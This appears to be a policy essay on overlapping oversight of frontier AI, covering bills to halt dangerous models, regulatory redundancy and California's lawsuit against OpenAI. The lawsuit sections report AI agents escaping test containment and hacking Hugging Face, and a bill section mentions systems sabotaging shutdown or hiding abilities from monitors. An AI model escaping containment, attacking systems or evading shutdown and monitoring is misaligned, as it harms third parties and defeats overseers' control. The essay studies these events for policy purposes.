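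American chemicals law shows what can happen when legislators change the default. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company could start making a new chemical 90 days after notifying the Environmental Protection Agency unless the agency acted. In 2016 Congress required the agency to decide on each chemical before production could start. The Government Accountability Office found that, from 2017 to 2022, the agency typically finished these reviews within 90 days less than 10% of the time. Under the old rule, companies could have started making many of those chemicals before the agency finished its reviews.

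### OpenAI's proposed deadline

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, evaluate the most capable models before release. The proposal would let a developer release its model without penalty if the center missed a deadline set by law, even for lack of staff or hardware.

The proposal is weaker than deemed approval because the center could not stop a model from going on sale, even after a very poor evaluation. It could recommend changes, and the developer would have to publish the findings and explain its response. Missing the deadline would deprive the public of that information.

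Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary named after OpenAI's paper, objects that the requirement would be weakest when the center was most overloaded. Khan argues that disclosure and later lawsuits may be enough for ordinary risks, but that a lawsuit cannot undo a catastrophe. Khan suggests matching the center's funding to its workload, or giving it a time-limited extension when it runs late.

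An extension would help with a temporary rush, such as three developers submitting models in the same week. It would not help an agency that receives 12 models a year and can review only 8, because the extra time would eventually run out too. OpenAI partly anticipates this problem by proposing that the evaluations become compulsory only after the center has enough expertise and capacity. Until then, developers could keep releasing models without an evaluation, and if Congress never funded the center, the requirement would not take effect.

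### Genetically modified crops in the EU

The EU's approval of genetically modified (GM) crops and foods is a long-running example of what happens when governments cannot agree. The European Food Safety Authority first assesses a product's safety. According to Seed World, a committee of member states then votes on it, and an appeal committee votes if the first reaches no decision. If the appeal committee also reaches no decision, the European Commission decides. Governments need a qualified majority either to approve or to reject a product.

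EU member states often failed to agree on whether to authorise GM crops. Times Higher Education's *Member States fail to agree on new GM authorisation* describes an early vote, in December 2003, on importing Bt11 sweet corn. GMWatch, which campaigns against GM crops, lists the January 2017 votes on growing three types of maize, and Greens/EFA, a group in the European Parliament, gives the totals from the appeal that March.

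| Vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bt11 sweet corn, imports, December 2003 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Bt11 and 1507 maize, cultivation, January 2017 | 8 | 13 | 7 |
| The same two maizes on appeal, March 2017 | 6 | 16 | 6 |
| MON810 maize, renewal for cultivation, January 2017 | 10 | 12 | 6 |
| The same maize on appeal, March 2017 | 8 | 14 | 6 |

On appeal, 16 of the 28 governments opposed the two new maizes. That was just enough countries to reject them, so the opponents must have fallen short of the other requirement, which was to represent 65% of the EU's population. Germany, the largest member state, had abstained in January. An abstention helps neither side reach a majority, so in practice it supports the default outcome.

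When EU governments could not agree on GM food and animal feed, the Commission usually approved it. It approved Bt11 sweet corn in May 2004 after ministers failed to agree. Agence Europe reports a similar failure in March 2019 over a Monsanto soybean and a maize, and notes that the rules treat such a vote as "no opinion" even when most governments are against. In 2015 the Commission acknowledged that a procedure meant for exceptional cases had become the norm for GM food and feed.

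The outcome was different for cultivation. According to capreform.eu's *GMO decision-making and the potential impact of Brexit*, the rules required the Commission to follow the food safety authority's advice and approve 1507 maize if the appeal failed, but the Commission had strong political reasons to wait. The maize's developer had applied in 2001, and in 2013 an EU court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act on the application. The Commission still did not approve the maize after the 2017 votes. The rules formally favoured approval, but the Commission had no effective deadline, so in practice the default for growers was no release until approval.

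The procedure avoided complete deadlock over food and feed but weakened the legitimacy of approvals. The unelected Commission approved products that most governments had declined to support. Governments could oppose or abstain to please voters at home and leave the Commission to take the blame. Jean-Claude Juncker promised to review the procedure when he became Commission president in 2014, and Greens/EFA called it undemocratic.

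The group opposes GM crops, and counting governments overstates the opposition. In January 2017, the 13 governments against the new maizes represented about a third of the EU's population, while the 8 in favour, including Britain, Italy and Spain, represented about 43%. The lack of a clear democratic mandate on either side is a better argument against leaving the choice to the Commission than the number of objecting governments.

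In 2015 the EU adopted a directive that lets a member state ban the cultivation of a GM crop on its own territory for reasons such as land use or farm policy, without having to dispute the crop's safety. Seventeen countries and parts of two others used it that year. In theory, a government that had banned a crop at home no longer needed to stop other countries from growing it.

The votes of January 2017 give this theory only limited support. Italy, Lithuania and the Netherlands had opted out but voted to let others grow the new maizes. However, 11 of the 13 governments that voted against had also opted out. They may have worried about pollen crossing borders, or found it awkward to approve a crop for other countries that they had banned at home.

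The Commission proposed a similar opt-out for GM food and feed, but the European Parliament rejected it by 577 votes to 75, partly because national bans could have led to border checks inside the single market. An opt-out would probably work even worse for frontier AI, because a national ban cannot stop cyberattacks from abroad.

### Federal proposals to stop a model

When officials are unsure how dangerous a model is, the burden of proof can decide the outcome. Suppose the evidence suggests a 30% chance that a model could carry out a catastrophic cyberattack. The model stays on sale if the government must show that this is more likely than not, but it must be withdrawn if the developer has to show that the chance is below 5%. The two rules give opposite results for any probability between 5% and 50%.

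Several federal proposals of 2026 would let the government stop a model. None of their published terms would require government approval for every release, so a model would remain available if an agency did nothing. The proposals differ in how the government would have to justify acting.

| Proposal | Who acts to stop a model | How the decision is tested |
|---|---|---|
| Senate negotiators' draft | The government | The company can sue in federal court |
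| Anthropic's draft | The government, through a court | The government must convince a judge |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce secretary | Commerce must justify the order if the developer asks for a hearing |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Homeland Security secretary | The company can ask the department to reconsider |
| SAFE AI Act | The federal government | Sponsors promise due process, without details in their announcement |

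Under the Senate draft, the company would have to start the lawsuit while its model was off the market, so a slow court would favour the government. A judge would normally ask whether officials had acted lawfully and reasonably, which is easier for the government to show than that the model is dangerous. But the terms were unsettled in September. Stan reports that senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were still negotiating how much power the government should have, and that the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests.

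Anthropic's draft bill would reverse who benefits from delay. The government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), a judge in Washington, D.C., would decide. Unless the judge granted a temporary order, the model could stay on sale while the government made its case.

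Much of the evidence would come from evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. The developer could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result, and the evaluators would have 72 hours after an assessment to report an imminent risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator might still hesitate to make a finding if it could lose the client as a result.

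*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that Anthropic's draft bill might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. That would be true if the bill's court procedure replaced existing powers, since the Commerce Department took Fable 5 off the market in June without asking a judge. If the department could still use export controls, the bill would add another way to act. Anthropic's position had sounded stronger in June, when the company asked Congress to let the government block or delay dangerous releases (Quartz, 2026). A company spokesperson said the draft reflected those proposals.

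The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce secretary issue an order before proving that it is justified. A provisional order would need only a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk and would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. The developer could request a hearing, where Commerce would have to justify its order, and could then go to court.

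The expiry dates are the main difference from the controls on Fable 5, which stayed in place until officials lifted them. Under the FRONTIER Act, a model would become available again if officials did nothing. This protects developers from a forgotten or politically motivated order, but a short-staffed department could let a justified order lapse because it had not finished its analysis.

The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the bill provides no money for the new office that would administer it and does not oblige the commerce secretary to act on a warning. Independent evaluators would have to refer an imminent risk to the secretary within 72 hours, but only about five developers would be large enough to need an evaluator. The secretary's power to suspend models would apply to every frontier developer, even for models used only internally. Americans for Responsible Innovation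 objects that the bill still leaves the decision to release a dangerous model with its developer. That is true by default, but Commerce could suspend a model before its release if it learned of the danger in time.

The AI Kill Switch Act would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems whose training used over $100 million in computing and which brought in at least $500 million the year before for an operator offering them to others. Companies would have to keep the technical ability to shut these systems down. The secretary could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and the director of national intelligence, but neither could veto the order. A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of $20 million a day.

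This bill would require companies to report much smaller disasters than the one that triggers Commerce's power in the FRONTIER Act. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* lists unintended conduct that kills 10 people or causes $100 million in economic damage, as well as a system sabotaging a shutdown or hiding an ability from its monitors. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours. Companies would not have to report incidents that occur during structured testing or involve systems they do not offer to others. The bill would therefore probably not have covered the beginning of the July breach of Hugging Face, which involved an unreleased OpenAI model in a test, even though the sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach.

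Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the new term begins in January. The bill could conflict with the FRONTIER Act, which would make its own emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress passed both bills as introduced, a developer could argue in court that Homeland Security had no power to shut its model down in the most serious cases. Congress could avoid this by stating which department takes precedence.

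The SAFE AI Act is the least developed of these proposals. It would provide "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Who has to prove the danger, and how quickly, will determine whether that authority resembles the Senate's draft or Anthropic's.

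### Equivalence clauses

An equivalence clause lets a company satisfy one authority's rule by meeting another's, which can reduce duplicate work without abolishing either rule. California's SB 53 has such a clause for reporting critical safety incidents. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, he described it as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The clause provides for such a framework in case one is adopted later.

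California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal statute, regulation or guidance document that developers may follow to meet the state's reporting duty under SB 53. The federal standard must be at least substantially equivalent to California's and must aim to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. A developer that wants to rely on the federal standard must notify the office, and failing to meet that standard then violates SB 53. If the standard stops being equivalent, the office must revoke the designation.

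Until the office designates a federal standard, the developer must obey both governments' rules. After that, California relies on the federal standard until the office withdraws its approval. An understaffed office might therefore fail to designate a good federal standard, or to notice that one it has already designated has become weaker.

The clause has had little practical effect so far, because Congress has not passed a general reporting duty for frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline would be stricter than California's 15 days. But the bill, as introduced in July, would have displaced the state's reporting rules, so the clause would have had nothing to apply to. The clause would matter more if federal law set only minimum requirements, because both state and federal rules could then apply.

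The main objection to equivalence is that it imports the weaker regulator's mistakes. SB 53 allows California to accept a federal standard that does not require developers to send reports to the state. Suppose someone steals a model's weights, and the developer reports the theft only to a federal agency, which wrongly dismisses it as minor. California officials who might have seen the danger may never learn of the theft.

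European rules, for example, let banks operate across borders relying on their home country's supervision. The Icelandic bank Landsbanki collected savings from more than 300,000 people in Britain through its Icesave accounts, while Iceland's regulator was mainly responsible for supervising it. When the bank collapsed in October 2008, the British government had to compensate these savers. Comparing the two countries' laws would not have revealed how badly Iceland's regulator was coping, because the rules were similar on paper.

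SB 53 partly protects against this because California's attorney general can still sue a developer that breaks the designated federal standard, but that helps only if the state finds out about the violation. New York avoids part of this problem by demanding copies, which take developers little effort to send and give state officials a chance to notice what the federal agency missed.

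## Overlapping oversight as a safeguard against one regulator's failure

New York's demand for copies of incident reports is a form of backup that political scientists call redundancy. Whether it makes oversight more reliable depends largely on how the regulators respond to each other.

### Landau's case for duplication

The political scientist Martin Landau opened his 1969 article *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* by describing a flight he had taken. Something went wrong with the rudder, but the pilot landed safely by using other features of the plane. Landau wrote that a commercial airliner is "a very redundant system", and he thought government agencies needed the same protection.

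Administrative reformers wanted organisations without overlap. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) quotes Landau's description of their ideal organisation, whose units are "wholly compatible, precisely connected, fully determined, and, therefore, perfectly reliable". But real units fail, and an organisation without backups needs every unit to work. For example, a regulator might be able to stop a dangerous practice only if someone reports it, an official sees why it matters and a lawyer brings a case. If each step independently works 90% of the time, all three work only about 73% of the time.

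A second regulator can catch violations that the first misses. Suppose two regulators each catch 60% of violations, and each fails independently of the other. They both miss a violation with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so together they catch 84%. A third like them would raise the figure to 93.6%. Unreliable regulators can therefore make up a fairly reliable system, although each new one adds less than the one before.

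Landau also argued that an organisation with the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect its own errors, as quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021). A lone watchdog that catches 60 violations cannot know how many it missed. If two independent watchdogs each catch 60, and 36 cases appear on both lists, then the second caught 36 of the first one's 60 cases, which suggests that it catches about 60% of all violations. Since it caught 60 in total, there were probably about 100 violations, and the two watchdogs together missed about 16.

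These benefits require the overseers to fail independently. Jonathan Bendor, quoted by Farnam Street, used the example of a car with two separate brake circuits. If each fails one time in ten, both fail together one time in a hundred. But if both circuits drew on the same tank of fluid, one leak could disable both. Similarly, reviewers who rely on the same test can all miss the same danger.

Each watchdog must also be able to act alone. If each needed the other's agreement to bring a case, the pair would stop only the 36% of violations that both had caught, which is fewer than one watchdog would stop alone. Landau counted both concurrent powers and vetoes among the redundancies in the US Constitution. A veto over legislation provides a second chance to stop a bad law, but letting one regulator veto another's enforcement makes enforcement more likely to fail.

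Redundancy has drawbacks even when it works. If two watchdogs make independent errors and each wrongly accuses 5% of law-abiding companies, together they accuse 9.75%. Companies also have to deal with more officials. *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, a study of public-private partnerships in China by Xiong, Wang and colleagues, found that overlapping agencies raised contractors' compliance costs. But Foarta (2022), in *How Organizational Capacity Can Improve Electoral Accountability*, argues that giving one policy to several agencies of different ability can help voters hold politicians to account, even though the arrangement looks inefficient.

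### When each watchdog relies on the other

The 84% figure assumes that each agency works as hard as it would alone. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) drops that assumption. In its model, a politician decides how many agencies to assign to a task, and each agency then chooses how much effort to put in. Because any agency's success benefits all of them, each is tempted to leave the work to the others, and several agencies may achieve less than one.

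Adding a second watchdog can reduce the share of violations caught if both watchdogs slacken enough. Suppose a single watchdog would catch 60% of violations. Two watchdogs that each independently catch a share *p* would together catch 1 − (1 − *p*)², which equals 60% when *p* is about 0.37. If both fall below that level, together they catch less than the single watchdog would.

A model much simpler than Ting's shows that a fall of this size is plausible. Suppose an agency values catching a violation at 0.6, whoever catches it, and that catching a share *p* of violations takes *p*²/2 in effort. Working alone, the agency does best at *p* = 0.6. If another agency catches a share *q*, the first agency's effort matters only when the other one fails, so its best choice falls to 0.6 × (1 − *q*). When both agencies reason this way, each settles at 0.6/1.6 = 0.375. Together they catch 61%, so the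 second agency adds about one percentage point.

The table repeats the calculation for agencies that care less or more about catching violations.

| Caught by one agency alone | Caught by each of two agencies | Caught by the two together |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 23% | 41% |
| 60% | 37.5% | 61% |
| 80% | 44% | 69% |

In this model, a second regulator helps when the first is half-hearted and does harm when the first is diligent. Ting reached a related conclusion, that redundancy is most useful to a politician when the agencies do not share the politician's goals, and less useful when even one agency's goals are close to the politician's.

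The result changes if an agency is embarrassed when the other catches a violation it missed. Suppose each agency in the 60% case loses 0.6 whenever this happens. That loss exactly offsets the temptation to slacken, so each agency again catches 60% of violations and the pair catches 84%. Legislators who want two regulators to check each other therefore have a reason to publish which one found each problem.

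### Gaps that every agency leaves to another

Regulators can slacken so far that none of them acts. The law professor William Buzbee described this in 2003 as a "regulatory commons". Some problems, such as urban sprawl, fall partly within the powers of many local, state and federal bodies. An official who tackles such a problem bears the full political burden but shares the credit, while one who ignores it can blame everybody else. Each body may therefore wait for another to act, even though several could.

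A gap can also arise because no agency has the power to act. Jacob Gersen, another law professor, called this underlap in a 2006 article. In both underlap and a regulatory commons, an outsider sees a danger that no regulator responds to. Fixing underlap requires a new legal power, whereas regulators in a regulatory commons already have the powers and need a reason to use them.

A statute can let a second regulator act when the first does not. Gersen (2014), in *Administrative Law Goes to Wall Street*, examines shared jurisdiction under the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform law of 2010, including schemes he labels "either-or enforcement" and "mother-may-I". The Act gives the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau the main responsibility for enforcing consumer law against large banks. A bank's other federal regulator can recommend a case to the bureau, and can bring the case itself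 if the bureau has not begun one within 120 days.

Under the EU's Digital Omnibus, Poland can ask the AI Office to investigate an American developer's hiring program, but it can't act itself if the office declines. A backup power like the one in Dodd-Frank would let Poland act in that case while keeping the AI Office as the single lead regulator.

*Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, a 2012 article by Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi, surveys tools for managing shared powers, including duties to consult other agencies, written agreements about who does what, jointly written rules, and coordination by the White House. In 2010, for example, the federal environmental and road safety agencies issued joint standards for cars so that manufacturers would not face conflicting rules on greenhouse gases and fuel economy. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, praised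 the article for moving beyond administrative law's usual focus on one agency at a time.

Coordination can also reduce the independence that makes a second regulator useful. If two agencies agree that one will investigate an incident and the other will rely on its findings, they save work, but the second agency no longer checks the first. They could instead agree to share documents and reach separate conclusions. The White House can coordinate federal agencies, but it has no authority over California's attorney general or the EU's AI Office, so those two would have to cooperate voluntarily.

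### When federal and state examiners took turns

American banking provides an example of two regulators checking the same companies. States license many banks, and federal law has state examiners take turns with a federal regulator, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), in examining most of the smaller ones. Examinations take place every 12 or 18 months, depending on a bank's size and condition. Both sets of examiners apply the same rules and rate banks on the same CAMELS scale, from 1 for the soundest to 5 for the weakest. The rating covers capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk.

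*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013; final version 2014) used this rotation as a natural experiment. It covered examinations from 1996 to 2010 of state-licensed banks with less than $10 billion in assets. The law fixed the schedule in advance, so neither the bank nor the regulators could choose who examined it next. The study could therefore compare how the same bank fared under each regulator. Comparing all federal ratings with all state ratings could mislead, because one side might have examined weaker banks.

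Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* reports that, among banks under the FDIC, the federal agency made 65% of the downgrades and the states 35%. State examiners then undid some of the federal downgrades by upgrading banks more often. Under federal examiners, the same banks also reported more bad loans, lower profits and more capital relative to their assets.

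What happened to the banks afterwards suggests that the gap in ratings arose because the states were too lenient, rather than because federal examiners were too harsh. Agarwal and colleagues found that the more lenient a state was towards a bank compared with the federal regulator, the more likely the bank was to get into severe trouble later. State regulators disputed some of the data and complained that two of the four researchers worked for the Federal Reserve system. That is a fair reason to look closely at how the study treated the ratings, but the banks' later trouble is harder to explain away.

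An earlier version of *Inconsistent Regulators*, by Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, attributed part of the difference to regulatory capture, meaning that the industry had too much influence over its supervisors. The 2013 version found no support for corruption as an explanation, including supervisors' hope of a later job in banking, and pointed instead to the states' greater concern for their local economies and their smaller staffs and budgets.

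The study supports part of Landau's argument. If a state examiner let a problem pass, a tougher federal examiner usually arrived within a year or so. But the two examiners' oversight did not combine as the watchdogs' did in the 84% example, because each examiner could reverse the other. A bank that received ratings of 2, 3, 2 and 3 at four successive examinations might have waited for the next state visit instead of fixing its loan book. The earlier version of the paper warned that such inconsistency can delay corrective action and make banks' operations vary needlessly.

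The study cannot show whether either regulator worked less hard because the other existed. Every bank in it had both a state and a federal regulator, so there is no record of how hard either would have worked alone. National banks had only one examining agency, but they are a poor comparison because they differ from state banks in too many other ways and because banks can change regulators.

For frontier AI, this suggests that two regulators should be able to act separately but not cancel each other's findings. For example, if New York's office judged an incident serious and a federal agency judged it minor, both assessments should stand until a court or legislature settled the matter.

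### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, even though the company has its headquarters in that city. The suit concerns the July breach of Hugging Face's systems and other incidents in which OpenAI lost control of AI agents during testing. It counts against the view that concern for the local economy makes state regulators lenient.

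California Attorney General Bonta makes three main allegations against OpenAI in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The first is that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. Bonta says that it removed protections that its public models have, that in the weeks before the breach it missed or ignored signs that agents had left the test environment, and that it learned of the breach from Hugging Face. The second allegation is that OpenAI misled customers and the public by promising secure testing and constant oversight, and the third is that it then obstructed his investigation. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint contrasts more than 80 incidents that the company admitted to investigators with the 27 it had made public.

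The suit relies on two general laws. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares. The nuisance claim is fairly novel, since people more often associate public nuisance with pollution or a blocked road than with software testing.

The complaint's title page does not cite SB 53, which may not fit these events well. Under that law, a loss of control is a critical safety incident mainly when someone is hurt or catastrophic risk materially rises, and the known harm in July was to computer systems and data. Hugging Face found that the intruders gained access to five customer datasets, according to Xinhua.

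Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. He also seeks repayment of money the company obtained improperly, its profits from the practices, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000. The total could be much larger if the court counted each customer OpenAI misled as a violation. For a company of this size, an order to change how it tests models would probably matter more than the penalties.

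OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that since July the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He added that OpenAI would keep working constructively with Bonta's office.

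The claim that the problem is industry-wide has some support. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, notes that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test. But if OpenAI promised constant oversight and did not provide it, its competitors' shortcomings would be no defence against the charge of deception.

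Bonta was also one of the officials who cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, under a binding agreement that required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. The agreement gave California a way to influence OpenAI that most states lack. It may also have made Bonta keener to act, since a serious failure after the restructuring could reflect badly on the agreement he signed. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) repeats his statement that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start".

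### What other authorities did about the same events

California was not the only authority to respond. The table shows what had become public by early December.

| Authority | Response to the summer's incidents | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| White House | Monitored the Hugging Face breach | None needed |
| Federal Trade Commission | Opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies | Federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices |
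| California attorney general | Investigated, then sued OpenAI | Unfair competition and public nuisance laws |
| EU AI Office | Sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal questions | AI Act |

The White House was monitoring the breach by July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed it, according to *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (Revell, 2026). *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reported the same day that the FBI had declined to comment.

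The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened its investigation in the summer but did not confirm it until September 30. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which draws on CBS and ABC reporting, notes that the agency planned to ask METR for information too. The Associated Press's *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) adds that other technology companies had disclosed similar incidents. The FTC had not publicly brought a case by the time California sued.

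Federal prosecutors face a harder problem, because the main federal hacking law requires them to prove that a defendant knew the access was unauthorised, and no employee told the agents to attack anybody. Leonard Bailey, who once led a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, said in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) that he would not bring such a charge under the present law. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer in private practice, disagreed, arguing that a company might plausibly plead ignorance the first time, but not after several incidents. If Bailey is right, criminal law has a gap here, because the same acts by a human employee would probably be a crime.

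The EU may have a similar gap. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape a test environment. According to a legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a developer's duties begin only when it places a model on the market. An experimental model its developer never meant to release could therefore fall outside the Act, however dangerous it was. American state laws apply slightly earlier, according to the same commentary, through rules on the risks of internal use and, in Illinois, annual audits, but their main disclosure duties still begin at deployment.

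Florida had sued OpenAI on June 1, before the summer's incidents. Its complaint also relies on laws on deceptive practices and public nuisance, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). But the case concerns the harm that ChatGPT allegedly does to its users, so although OpenAI must answer to another state, the case does not add a second review of how the company tests its models.

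### Redundancy, duplication or a substitute

In *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*, a paper on military planning, Blanken and Lepore distinguish "true redundancy" from "expanded capacity", "portfolio diversification" and "mission overlap". The same distinctions apply to AI. If two regulators divide a long list of incidents between them, they can handle more incidents, but neither checks the other's work.

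California's suit would be useful redundancy if the state caught something that other authorities had missed. The best evidence for this so far is that OpenAI disclosed more than 80 incidents to Bonta's investigators, when only 27 were public. The public learned the larger number from the lawsuit, but the FTC and the AI Office may already have known it. OpenAI's reply to the formal questions the AI Office sent after the summer's incidents would help settle the matter. If the reply covered only the 27 public incidents, California uncovered something the office had missed. If OpenAI told the office the full number before Bonta's office found out, California informed the public but did not correct another regulator's mistake.

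The argument that the suit is duplicative rests on how similar the federal and state investigations look. Both the FTC and Bonta can issue subpoenas and pursue the same company for unfair or deceptive practices. Lawyers could compare what each authority demands from OpenAI, and any orders that follow, to see how much they overlap. Sending the same files to two agencies is a small burden compared with orders that would require incompatible changes to OpenAI's test environment. So far, neither the federal investigation nor California's suit has produced any orders, and Bonta complains that OpenAI has given him too few documents, not that he has received the same ones as the FTC.

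The FTC started investigating before Bonta announced his own inquiry in September, so California is not a substitute for an absent federal regulator. But there is no federal rule on how developers must test dangerous models, and the FTC and California are both stretching general laws to cover the problem. The suit therefore looks more like a substitute for legislation. If Congress set binding testing standards and a federal agency enforced them well, a later suit like this one would add much less.

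Reliance on general laws also makes the two authorities less independent than they appear. If a judge decided that OpenAI's statements about its research did not mislead consumers, the same reasoning could defeat the FTC. Bonta's nuisance claim is less vulnerable to that reasoning because it depends on the danger to the public, not on what OpenAI promised. Both authorities also rely heavily on the company's records of what its agents did. The FTC plans to question METR, which could give it a source that OpenAI does not control.

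The next few months may also test Ting's argument. The FTC might close its investigation, citing California's suit. That would be a sensible division of labour if Bonta wins an order requiring safer testing, but a failure if he settles for a payment and nobody else examines the test environment. The AI Office, with 36 people in its evaluation unit, is similarly tempted to leave the work to an American court. So far there is no public sign that California's suit has slowed either regulator. If both continue and Bonta loses, OpenAI will still have to satisfy two regulators.

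## Forum shopping among regulators, courts and legislatures

In some fields outside AI, a company can choose which of several authorities decides its case, and it has a reason to pick the most lenient one. Lawyers call this forum shopping. Campaigners do it too, by filing suit in the court most likely to help them. OpenAI, by contrast, cannot choose whether the Federal Trade Commission or California's attorney general investigates it. Most of the evidence on forum shopping comes from data protection and banking, so applying it to frontier AI is an inference.

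### When a company can choose its regulator

Forum shopping is possible when several authorities could each make a binding decision on the same matter, their decisions are likely to differ, and the party choosing between them controls what brings the matter under one authority's jurisdiction. This might be the location of a head office, the type of licence a company holds or the court where a plaintiff files.

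Suppose a company sells the same AI product in countries A, B and C. Meeting the safety rules costs €10 million a year in A, €6 million in B and €1 million in C. A product that meets A's rules also meets B's and C's.

| Where the company has its head office | Yearly cost if each country's rules cover everything sold there | Yearly cost if only the home country's rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| A | €10 million | €10 million |
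| B | €10 million | €6 million |
| C | €10 million | €1 million |

Moving the head office from A to C saves the company €9 million a year if the rules depend on where it is established, but nothing if they depend on where it sells its product. California's SB 53 does not depend on the location of a developer's head office, so a developer can't avoid it by moving that office to Texas. The EU's AI Act also covers models sold in the EU from abroad, and because the AI Office alone supervises these models, developers can't choose among national regulators.

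A company that moves to country C for its cheaper rules is forum shopping. If country A weakens its own rules to keep the company, it is engaging in regulatory competition. Suppose moving would cost the company the equivalent of €4 million a year. A could keep it only by cutting the cost of complying with its rules to €5 million or less. If B and C responded with cuts of their own, the three countries would be in a race to the bottom.

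A company that asks jurisdiction A's legislature for weaker rules is lobbying, because it wants the same authority to decide differently. A company that stops selling in A has left the market, and it escapes A's rules only by giving up its customers there.

### Ireland and the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers any company that offers services to people in the EU, wherever the company is based. But under its one-stop shop mechanism, the lead authority is the regulator in the country where the company has its main EU base, which for most of the large American platforms is Ireland.

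In 2018, shortly before the GDPR took effect, Facebook transferred responsibility for about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from its Irish subsidiary to its American parent. Those users would otherwise have come under the regulation. Facebook could not remove its European users from the GDPR in the same way.

These companies may not have chosen Ireland for its privacy regulator. Google and Facebook set up in Dublin years before the GDPR, and Ireland also offered low corporate tax and an English-speaking workforce.

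In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about a month. The authority could act alone because OpenAI had no establishment in the EU. OpenAI then opened an office in Dublin, and in February 2024 its Irish subsidiary took over responsibility for European users' data. The Italian authority had to pass the file on any continuing violations to its Irish counterpart. OpenAI had ordinary business reasons to open a European office, but the move also meant that the Irish authority would lead its cases, instead of any of the 27 national authorities acting alone.

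Critics say Ireland's Data Protection Commission has been too lenient. *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) cites a figure from Max Schrems, founder of the privacy group noyb, that the commission dismisses 99.93% of complaints without a substantive decision. The paper adds that the commission has never completed an inquiry into Google.

The percentage is misleading. It appears to date from 2021, when noyb compared the six or seven formal decisions that Ireland expected to issue that year with about 10,000 complaints. Seven decisions for 10,000 complaints would leave 99.93% without one. But a complaint can end without a formal decision if the company hands over the data or settles the dispute, and Irish law then treats it as withdrawn. In its annual report for 2024, the commission reported receiving about 11,000 new cases from individuals and resolving about 10,500, some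 2,400 of them through its formal complaints process.

The official figures don't settle the argument either. A resolved case may be one in which the person gave up, so the figures are evidence that the commission handles its correspondence, but not that it finds and punishes violations.

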